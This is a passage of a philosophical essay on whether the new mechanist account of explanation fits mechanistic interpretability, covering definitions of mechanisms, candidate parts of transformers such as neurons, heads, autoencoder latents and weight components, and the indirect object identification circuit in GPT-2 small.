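# Neural network circuits as mechanisms: the new mechanist philosophy of science applied to interpretability

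## What the new mechanists mean by a mechanism, and what a trained network contains

The new mechanism is a movement in the philosophy of science that took shape in the 1990s and 2000s. Its members hold that many sciences, especially biology, explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it. The phenomenon is a behaviour or capacity of a whole system, and the mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities bring it about. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field of artificial intelligence research in which researchers study the insides of neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which an automatic training procedure sets by repeated correction on examples. Nobody plans the resulting arrangement, so researchers have to discover it, much as physiologists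 had to discover what the organs do. They describe their findings in terms of components, functions and circuits, and several philosophers now argue that the new mechanists' account of explanation fits this work.

### From laws to mechanisms

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science worked with the covering-law model of explanation, developed by Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists. On this model, an explanation is an argument whose premises state general laws and particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reviews the standard objections, most of which concern arguments that have this form but explain nothing. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the laws of optics together entail the pole's height, but the shadow does not explain the height.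 Similarly, a falling barometer lets one predict a storm but does not help explain why the storm occurs.

Biology raised a further difficulty because it has few laws to use as premises. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, observed that Ohm's law describes some of what happens when one neuron signals to another, but that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Even a good generalization may only restate the problem. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, gave the example of cellular respiration, in which a cell can make only a limited amount of ATP (the molecule in which cells store energy) from the oxygen it consumes. A biologist who learns of this limit will still want to know why it exists. It exists because the main reaction that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence that uses up the oxygen. This is a fact about how the process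 works, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore say that biologists "explain why by explaining how".

Both papers also counted uses of the word "mechanism". Machamer and colleagues found 597 in titles and abstracts of *Nature* and its sister journals between 1992 and 1997, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen found 302 article titles that paired "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that paired it with "law". These counts show what biologists call their explanations, but the philosophers had to work out for themselves what makes those explanations good.

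Many of them had studied or taught in programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh, and they argued from detailed case studies. Wesley Salmon, at Pittsburgh, had distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation traces the causes that led up to something, as when we say a heart is racing because the person has just run upstairs. A constitutive explanation describes the activity inside a system that makes it work, as when a physiologist explains how a heart pumps. Salmon developed only the etiological kind, and the new mechanists worked mainly on the constitutive kind. They took the word "mechanism" from scientists and did not mean by it the pushing and pulling of seventeenth-century mechanical philosophy. A mechanism in their sense may involve chance or run in loops, and its components may be scattered across the system.

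### Four definitions and a heart

Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate their account with the heart, which also works as an example for the other accounts. The phenomenon is the pumping of blood. The heart has four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. On each side, blood passes from an atrium through a valve into a ventricle, then through a second valve into an artery. The pumping depends on this layout and on the timing of the contractions, which another part, the pacemaker, regulates.

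*Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (Glennan 1996) defines the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour by "the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" through its component parts, their operations and their organization. After a decade of such proposals, Glennan and others settled on a minimal definition, now accepted by most new mechanists, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts, or entities, "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon".

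The heart satisfies all four. They come apart over three further demands.

| Definition | Must it work regularly? | Must it have a function? | Must its parts be separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennan | Yes, since causal laws govern the interactions | No | Yes, at least in principle |
| Machamer and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Minimal definition | No | No | No |

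Glennan's account introduced regularity through laws. Glennan did not treat these laws as basic. On this view, every law except the fundamental laws of physics holds because of some mechanism. Machamer and colleagues objected that direct causal laws are rare in the sciences they knew, and that talk of interaction leaves out how the change comes about. They replaced laws with activities, which are the things entities do that produce change. On their view, a mechanism needs both entities and activities. A valve has to close to prevent anything, and closing requires a valve or something like it. They still required regularity. A mechanism, they wrote, works "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions", and a full description of one has no gaps between stages. If a physiologist knew that the ventricle fills and that blood then appears in the artery, but not that the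 ventricle contracts, the description would lack the activity that links the two stages.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that starting and finishing conditions encourage people to think of mechanisms as assembly lines. A heart, for example, has no finishing condition before death, and it adjusts continuously to the body around it. Other critics wanted to include mechanisms that run only once, so the minimal definition no longer requires regularity.

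The heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise as its valves shut. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition requires a mechanism to have a function. By that definition, the noise is at best a by-product of a structure whose function is something else. The minimal definition has no such requirement, so the noise can count as a phenomenon with its own mechanism, which shares the valves with the pumping mechanism but differs from it elsewhere. The boundary of a mechanism therefore depends on the phenomenon being explained. Which parts fall inside the boundary depends on constitutive relevance, the new mechanists' term for the relation between a phenomenon and the parts that belong to its mechanism.

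Separability is the hardest requirement for neural networks to meet. Glennan held that the parts of a mechanism must have some reality apart from their place in it, so that one could in principle remove a part and study it in another setting. Heart valves meet this requirement, since surgeons replace them and engineers test them on benches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is perhaps too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. In 2002, James Woodward proposed a different condition, that it should be possible to change how one component behaves without changing how the others respond. The minimal definition of a mechanism includes neither condition, so it admits systems whose parts are only partly separable, which Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable.

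Some critics complain that the minimal definition is so lenient that almost anything qualifies as a mechanism, and its terms can indeed be read loosely or strictly. A neural network might therefore qualify on the loosest reading without anyone having learned much about it. Finding out how strict a reading it can satisfy is more informative.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017, and interpretability researchers study transformers more than any other kind of network. Suppose a transformer language model receives the text "The heart fills with". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The model then uses these vectors to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A competent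 model will give "blood" a high probability.

The network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text comes in. The network computes the activations from each text, so they differ from one text to the next. Similarly, a heart's anatomy stays the same from beat to beat while the pressures inside it rise and fall.

A transformer consists of a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither of these overwrites the vectors that reach it. Each computes an update and adds it on. If X stands for the vectors at all the token positions as they enter a layer, then, in a simplified version of the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research:

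X′ = X + Attn(X)

X″ = X′ + MLP(X′)

X″ then enters the next layer. The running sum, called the residual stream, equals the original token vectors plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. (The equations leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of separate components. These contributions are not independent, though, since each module computes its update from a total that already includes the earlier updates.

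An attention module contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, and converts the scores into proportions that add up to one:

A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

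Here Q and K hold the queries and keys for all positions, and d is the length of each query. The head mixes the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix turns the mixture into an update for the residual stream. In the example, a head at the last position might attend mostly to "heart", and so bring information about the organ to the position where the network predicts the next word.

An MLP, by contrast, treats each position separately. For the vector x at one position it computes:

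MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ converts x into a much longer vector, whose entries are the MLP's neurons. The function σ then acts on each neuron separately (a common choice sets negative values to zero), and W₂ converts the result back to a vector the size of the stream. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. MLPs often seem to transform information and to retrieve stored facts, such as that hearts contain blood.

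Programmers choose the number of layers, heads and neurons before training begins, but not what each head or neuron will do. Researchers have developed their own vocabulary to describe those roles.

A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, that researchers take to stand for a property of the input, such as being about the body. Barez and colleagues add the condition that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change the behaviour that goes with the property. Researchers also use "feature" for the property itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, which is something inside the system, and the content it carries. Only the vehicle, in this case the activation pattern, could be part of a mechanism.

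Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

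A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph that researchers take to carry out a given behaviour. The computational graph shows which computations feed into which. A circuit's nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges show how information flows between them. In the heart example, the circuit might contain the head that attends to "heart" and an MLP that maps the organ to what it contains.

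Researchers test such a proposal by intervening on the activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or its value on some other input. If the model then stops predicting "blood", the component mattered for that prediction. Activation patching uses two inputs, say "The heart fills with" and "The lung fills with". The researcher copies one component's activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the prediction moves from "air" towards "blood". A large shift suggests that the component carries information about which organ the text mentions.

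### Where the two fields meet

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organization of a model's activations, of the units that represent things in them, or of the transformations applied to them, which together produce a behaviour. Replacing some of their terms with "entities" and "activities" would nearly give the minimal definition, but this similarity does little to show that the philosophers' account applies to neural networks. Machamer and colleagues limited their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology. They suspected that it would apply to many other sciences but left the question open, so the case for extending it to neural networks had to come from elsewhere.

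Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate complex AI systems as life scientists investigate organisms, using coordinated strategies to uncover how the components work together. They object that most methods in explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI decisions intelligible, account for single outputs and leave the system as a whole obscure. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that picks out the influential parts of an image would have pointed to the label without showing why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes sense of the mistake.

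Rabiza holds that the mechanists' strategies for discovery work on neural networks whether or not the networks are genuine mechanisms. Williams and colleagues agree that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations, but deny that a network has one true decomposition into parts. In their view, the best division depends on one's purpose. They point out that the experimenter's choices can make a sparse autoencoder yield more or fewer features, and that nobody has a principled way to pick the right number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations that concern the network itself, refer to real entities, trace causes step by step and could turn out false.

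Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Williams and colleagues about what features are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, unseen things whose existence researchers must first posit and then establish, and they require an explanation to match the steps inside the model as well as its outputs. Williams and colleagues think a list of features depends partly on the purpose it is made for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the right degree of precision depends on who is asking and why, which narrows the disagreement. But this concession is about how finely to describe the parts, and they still assume that there are parts to describe.

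Of the requirements on which the definitions differ, regularity should be easy for a trained network to meet, because a network with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it receives the same input. Function is more open to argument. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, and it is not obvious whether that gives any particular head a function of its own. It is harder still to say whether trained networks have parts of the kind that these definitions presuppose. A heart has chambers and valves that an anatomist can see and a surgeon can remove. A transformer has heads and neurons, which its programmers specify before training, and it may also have features, which researchers infer afterwards with the help of a second network.

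## Entities: which parts of a network could count as components

An attention head can belong to a mechanism only if it is a part of the network in the relevant sense, and not everything inside a system is. What happens in the middle third of a heart affects pumping, for example, but no physiologist explains pumping by describing what the middle third does. Even for hearts, it is surprisingly hard to say why chambers and valves count as parts and the middle third doesn't.

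### What makes something a part

Glennan answered that one could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology who influenced many of the early mechanists, focused instead on detection, and called something robust if several independent methods detect it. A dark spot in a micrograph may come from the stain, but if an instrument that works on another principle shows the same spot, the stain probably didn't cause it. Carl Craver later made robustness a condition on components, which should be detectable "with a variety of causally and theoretically independent devices".

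Machamer and colleagues, among others, start from activities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, parts are whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon, and one finds a part's boundaries only after finding out what it does. For example, the heart's pacemaker is a patch of tissue with no wall around it, but physiologists count it as a part because it sets the rhythm.

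### The quarter-neuron

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no adequate standard for carving a system into parts. The example is a biological neuron, which releases neurotransmitter at one end when it receives some at the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter opens channels in the membrane, sodium rushes in, and a wave of further openings travels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. One could instead divide the neuron crosswise into four chunks and say that neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitter. This second account is true and cites real causes, but it fails as an explanation.

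Independent detection does not rule out the quarter-neuron. An electron micrograph records the density of the material, and the scientist decides where one part ends and the next begins. Ordinary instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron as readily as those of a protein channel. Intervening doesn't rule it out either, because disturbing a quarter-neuron disturbs neurotransmitter release. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons even pass Craver's mutual manipulability test, which requires that changing the part changes the phenomenon and vice versa. Glennan's criterion doesn't obviously exclude them either, since one could in principle cut out a quarter-neuron and study it in a dish.

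Franklin-Hall sees more promise in Craver's suggestion that a component has a stable cluster of properties. If any degree of stability is enough, chunks such as a quarter of a neuron count as components. If components must be the most stable things available, biologists will have to give up proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and explain everything with basic physics. A compromise, requiring a part's relevant properties to hold steady wherever the neuron works, still admits the chunks, because the relevant property of a quarter-neuron is that it passes the change along, and it generally does so wherever the neuron works. A mechanist could object that this property is artificial, but would then need a theory of which properties are good in order to say which parts are.

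Franklin-Hall compares letting scientists decide what counts as a component to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognize as one. Williams and colleagues, who reject the idea of one true decomposition, would judge each way of dividing a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that researchers can test at neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a neuron that responds selectively to something should check whether the other neurons still carry out the computation without it, and those who find a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few would suffice.

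Although Hu and colleagues are not answering Franklin-Hall, their test counts against treating quarter-neurons as components, because a finer search would show that most of the material in each chunk plays no part in the release. But an even finer search would replace the channels with their atoms. Hu and colleagues say that the phenomenon constrains which level is right, but give no general rule for where to stop.

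### Neurons and directions

A researcher can remove an artificial neuron from an MLP by setting its activation to zero. Saying what the neuron does is harder, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

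For example, the activations of two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a network nevertheless represents three features in this plane, using directions 120 degrees apart: (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). (For simplicity, this allows negative activations.) The second neuron then responds to all three features and the first to two, so both are polysemantic. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a very large number of directions can be nearly at right angles to each other. Features represented this way seldom interfere with each other as long as few are present at once.

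If features are directions, the number of active parts can depend on how one describes the activation. When two neurons both have an activation of 2, the activation vector is (2, 2), and two things are active in the basis of neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes them point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation along the first new axis is (2 + 2)/√2, or about 2.83, and along the second it is (−2 + 2)/√2, or 0, so only one direction is active. Both are complete descriptions of the same network state.

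Inside an MLP, the activation function σ gives a reason to favor neurons over other directions when facing the carving problem. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, its result depends on the axes. Suppose σ sets negative values to zero and the input is (2, −2). Applied to the neurons, σ gives (2, 0). In the rotated basis the same input is (0, −2.83), so applying σ there would give (0, 0), a different computation. The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries. Leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing any output.

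Recent evidence also favours neurons. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they doubted that a few neurons could account for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and traced circuits using the neurons. The mechanist account also allows a part to do more than one thing, as when a heart valve stops backflow and makes a noise, so polysemanticity is a weaker objection to neurons than it may seem.

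Feature directions are harder to defend as parts. A plane contains infinitely many directions, and most of them are as arbitrary as a quarter-neuron, so there must be some further criterion for which ones count. Removing one feature also changes every other feature whose direction isn't exactly perpendicular to it. In the three-feature example, deleting everything along (0, 1) turns the feature at (0.87, −0.5) into (0.87, 0), and its strength along its own direction falls from 1 to 0.75. These changes should be much smaller in a space with many dimensions.

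### Autoencoders of different sizes and seeds

A sparse autoencoder chooses directions by learning a dictionary of latents, each with a direction and a rule for when it is active. Researchers at first hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. But enlarging the dictionary often led to feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one. For example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

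Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this hope. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down further). To test for completeness, they trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents had no close match in the smaller dictionary, and adding them generally improved its reconstruction of the activations. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that the dictionary of 768 lacked. The smaller dictionaries had therefore missed some information altogether.

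One way to test whether an autoencoder's latents are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on the directions that the first has learned. In one such test, the second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given such a list, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. These breakdowns are rough, since the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

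A mechanist can accept that latents are not atomic, since ventricles are parts of the heart even though they consist of cells. Leask and colleagues describe a more troublesome problem than nesting, using an example of coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, including "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, including "blue square", because training rewards it for using one latent where the small dictionary uses two. The larger dictionary would then have no separate latent for blue. Each of its latents would combine two from the smaller dictionary, so a researcher cannot treat either dictionary as a more detailed view of the other. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task, and remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

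Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

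The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often, and deleting the unstable ones still did much less harm to both. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic methods could still produce plausible descriptions of the latents. Stability across runs therefore depends on something the network acquires in training, which a plausible description does not require.

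Together, the unstable latents occupied a subspace (a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole) that was largely the same from run to run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues think that each autoencoder finds the same region but describes it with different axes, just as either set of axes can describe (2, 2). To test whether this could happen, they invented 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that a shared region can produce the instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

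This only partly satisfies Wimsatt's criterion, because all 96 runs used the same procedure, which is more like using one microscope 96 times than using 96 different instruments. A latent that recurs could still be an artefact of what autoencoder training in general rewards, as "blue square" would be. The stable latents have passed a test that many others fail, but Wimsatt would want another kind of method to find them too.

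### Parts in the weights

Another reason to hesitate over counting features as components is that they are found in activations. Activations are like the pressures in a heart, which are not among its parts, while the weights are more like its anatomy. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that activation methods have not yielded a canonical way to divide a model, and argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there.

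Parameter decomposition attempts this. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this family and pointed out that a standard factorization, singular value decomposition, cannot separate mechanisms in superposition. In later versions of the method, researchers write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a component that reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. If v is (0.71, 0.71) and the activation is (2, 2), the component reads 2.83 and adds 2.83 times u to the output. If the activation is (2, −2), it reads zero and adds nothing, so deleting it would not change the output on that input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore describes a component by what it reads, when it is active and what it writes, which comes very close to picking out parts by their activities.

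Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, so the researchers need conditions for a good one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components add up to the original weights, that the network use as few as possible on any input, and that each be as simple as possible. It says that components satisfying these conditions "comprise the network's mechanisms", though a new mechanist would call them parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, put more weight on a further condition, that one can wholly or partly delete any combination of the components not needed for an input without changing the output.

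Suppose a fraudulent decomposition had a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output for that text. Run one at a time, these components would reproduce the network perfectly without explaining how it works. Requiring that deletion be harmless in any combination rules this decomposition out, because the output must then stay correct even when some unneeded components are left in place. Here, those components would interfere with each other and spoil the output.

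Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 components they allowed, and an average of 205 at any one token position. When they repeated it with between half and four times the capacity, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 components each time, by a stricter count. In transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder trained to imitate an MLP, the number of latents used grew roughly in proportion to the number available. So this method seems to avoid feature splitting, at least in the small models tried so far.

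These conditions also give a partial reply to Franklin-Hall. A quarter of a network, such as one layer out of four, would fail them because the network uses it on every input. This reply works for a language model because the model does many different things. Franklin-Hall's neuron does only one thing and uses its channels each time, so the condition that a component be used on only some inputs could not be used to distinguish channels from quarters. The demand for simplicity might distinguish them, but Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no principled general measure of simplicity. They are therefore in much the same position as the mechanist who needs a theory of good properties.

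The components also meet the method's own standard only approximately. When the model ran with just the components that the method marked as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful ways to delete components marked as unneeded. The deletions found after 20 steps of search shifted the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where zero means no change), and those found after 320 steps produced a divergence of 40. They argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, since a search for harmful deletions can exploit faint interference in otherwise idle circuits. But they do not know how much robustness is enough. Some of their components also seem to do two unrelated jobs.

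### Attention heads

The same decomposition casts doubt on whether attention heads are parts. One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the preceding token, a common type that researchers call a previous token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of components, one in the query matrices and one in the key matrices. Both had weight in several heads. That alone is weak evidence, because the method decomposes the matrices of all six heads together, which allows components to span heads. The interventions are more persuasive. Deleting the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query components made little difference. Removing the interaction between the pair eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

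If this is right, researchers who describe the previous token head as the part that attends one token back have picked out the wrong component, because that activity belongs to something that spans several heads. A head is still easy to remove, and it may be the right unit for other behaviours, including those in the best-known circuits. The table compares the five candidates against the criteria.

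| Candidate | Can one remove it separately? | Do independent methods find it? | Does an activity pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Yes | The design specifies it, so nobody has to detect it | Partly: σ acts on each neuron, but many neurons have several roles |
| Attention head | Yes | The design specifies it | Partly: heads can share one activity |
| Feature direction | Not cleanly, if it overlaps with others | Depends on the direction | Not by itself, since something must read or write it |
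| Autoencoder latent | Not cleanly, for the same reason | About half recur across runs of one method | Only in part: the rule for when it is active belongs to the autoencoder |
| Weight component | Approximately, on inputs that do not need it | Not yet shown | Yes: it reads one direction and writes another |

By these criteria, weight components are the strongest candidates for parts in the activity-based sense, and neurons and heads are the strongest in Glennan's. No candidate clearly satisfies Wimsatt's criterion. The criterion is of little use for neurons and heads, because nobody doubts that they exist, and for candidates that have to be discovered, what researchers find still depends heavily on their method. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to extract only the weight components that matter for a chosen set of texts, which may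 make comparisons less work.

### Epistemically relevant elements

Kästner and Crook use a more permissive notion of a component. When they discuss mechanistic explanation, they treat a system's "epistemically relevant elements" as its components. These are any robust patterns that underlie or maintain the system's behaviour and bear on what a particular person wants to know, where a pattern is any arrangement that isn't random. They call a system opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of these elements.

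However, an epistemically relevant element need not be a component. Kästner and Crook count circuit motifs as epistemically relevant elements. Motifs are arrangements that recur in many places in a network, such as groups of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. A researcher can delete the neurons in one instance of a motif, but the motif itself is a resemblance between instances. Mechanists would call it a form of organization, and calling it a component would blur the distinction between the parts and their arrangement.

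Relevance also depends on who is asking, so an element can stop being epistemically relevant when the question changes. By contrast, once physiologists have settled that they are explaining pumping, the valves belong to the mechanism whether or not a particular physiologist cares about them. Knowing about quarter-neurons rarely helps anyone predict or repair anything, which gives Kästner and Crook a possible answer to the carving objection. But quarters might be useful to someone who only wanted to know how far a signal had travelled along the neuron, and the quarters could then qualify under this definition.

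So the notion is weaker than "component", even though Kästner and Crook also expect researchers to combine several sources of evidence and rule out rival explanations before accepting a pattern. This weakness can be an advantage with trained networks, because the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in run after run are robust patterns that a researcher may well need to know about, even if no single direction in them is a good candidate for a component.

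## Activities and organization: the indirect object identification circuit

One of the best-known circuits in a language model consists entirely of attention heads, despite the doubts about whether heads are parts. Researchers proposed it to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit is a useful example of activities and organization because its discoverers tried to say what each head does and which other heads it depends on.

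### Activities, operations and interactions

Machamer and colleagues describe activities as types of causes. They regard "cause" as an abstract word that means little until replaced by a more specific verb, such as "push", "burn" or "bind". In their example, pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin itself. They distinguish activities much as they distinguish entities, for instance by location, duration and which entities engage in them.

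Bechtel and Abrahamsen speak of operations instead, to draw attention to the parts involved. An operation typically has an active part, which starts it or keeps it going, and a passive part, which it changes. When a ventricle contracts, it is the active part and the blood is the passive part. Glennan speaks of "interactions", in which a change in one part causes a change in another, as when higher pressure in the ventricle increases the flow in the artery. Machamer and colleagues preferred activities because Glennan's description omits how the first change produces the second. Tabery argues in *Synthesizing Activities and Interactions in the Concept of a Mechanism* (2022, first published in 2004) that the two notions are complementary, since each emphasizes something the other lacks.

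In neural networks, interactions are much easier to find than activities. Activation patching can show that changing a head's output changes the prediction, which is an interaction in Glennan's sense, but it doesn't show what the head was doing. Saying that the head multiplies vectors by matrices doesn't help, because every head does that. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue similarly in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that writing out a whole language model as a single mathematical function would not explain why it behaves as it does in a particular context. To identify an activity, a researcher has to find out what a head does that most other heads don't.

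### What an attention head does

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, combine the four learned matrices of an attention head into two. The query and key matrices form W_QK, and the value and output matrices form W_OV. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then, leaving out scaling and normalization:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

update at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

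Softmax converts the scores into Aᵢⱼ, the proportion of attention the head gives to position j when it updates position i. W_QK therefore determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call these the head's QK and OV circuits, though both are much smaller than a circuit of several heads.

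Suppose a head at the last word of the example sentence can attend only to "Mary", "John" and "store", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into proportions of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If W_OV converts a name's vector into one that makes the same name more likely as the next word, the head will favour "Mary" strongly and "John" slightly. The head would instead make "Mary" less likely if W_OV reversed the sign, and it might copy "John" if the scores were different. So "copying Mary's name to the last position" describes what both matrices do together. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's terms, the head is the active part of this operation, and the residual stream at the last position is the passive part.

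### How the circuit gets from "John" to "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues tested it on sentences they made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives each word a raw score, called a logit, before it assigns probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this circuit as a reference point, reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it required the correct name to score higher than every other word, not just the other name.

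To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first, but only along the direct path to a chosen destination. If this reduced the difference between the logits, the head had been supplying that destination with useful information. They started with the output as the destination, found the heads that acted on it directly, then searched for the heads that acted on those, and so on.

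They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. Five of the classes carry out the main steps, in roughly this order (the layers count from zero):

1. Two previous token heads, in layers 2 and 4, act at "went", the word after the first "John". They attend to the word before and write information about "John" into the residual stream at "went".
2. Three duplicate token heads, in layers 0 and 3, act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
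3. Four induction heads, in layers 5 and 6, also act at the second "John". They attend to "went", because the previous token heads have marked it as the word that followed "John". Their output also indicates where the first "John" was.
4. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"), in layers 7 and 8, act at the final "to". They give the second "John" 0.51 of their attention on average, and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. This changes the queries of the next group, so that they attend less to "John".
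5. Three name mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, also act at "to". They give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average and copy the name into the prediction.

Two negative name mover heads also attend to names but make them less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The remaining eight are backup name mover heads, which mostly take over the copying when researchers ablate the regular name movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the 26 heads preserved 87% of the difference between the logits.

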